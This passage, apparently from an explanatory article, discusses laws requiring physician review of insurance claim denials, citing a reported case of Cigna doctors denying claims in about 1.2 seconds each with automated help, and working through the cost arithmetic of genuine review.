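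The effect of these laws depends on how carefully doctors review the claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 doctors working full time for a year.

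Arizona's wording rules out 1.2-second reviews, but a regulator can enforce it only with records of how long reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the software. Proper review also changes which claims are worth disputing. If ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $25, an insurer loses money by denying a $20 test, even when the denial is correct.
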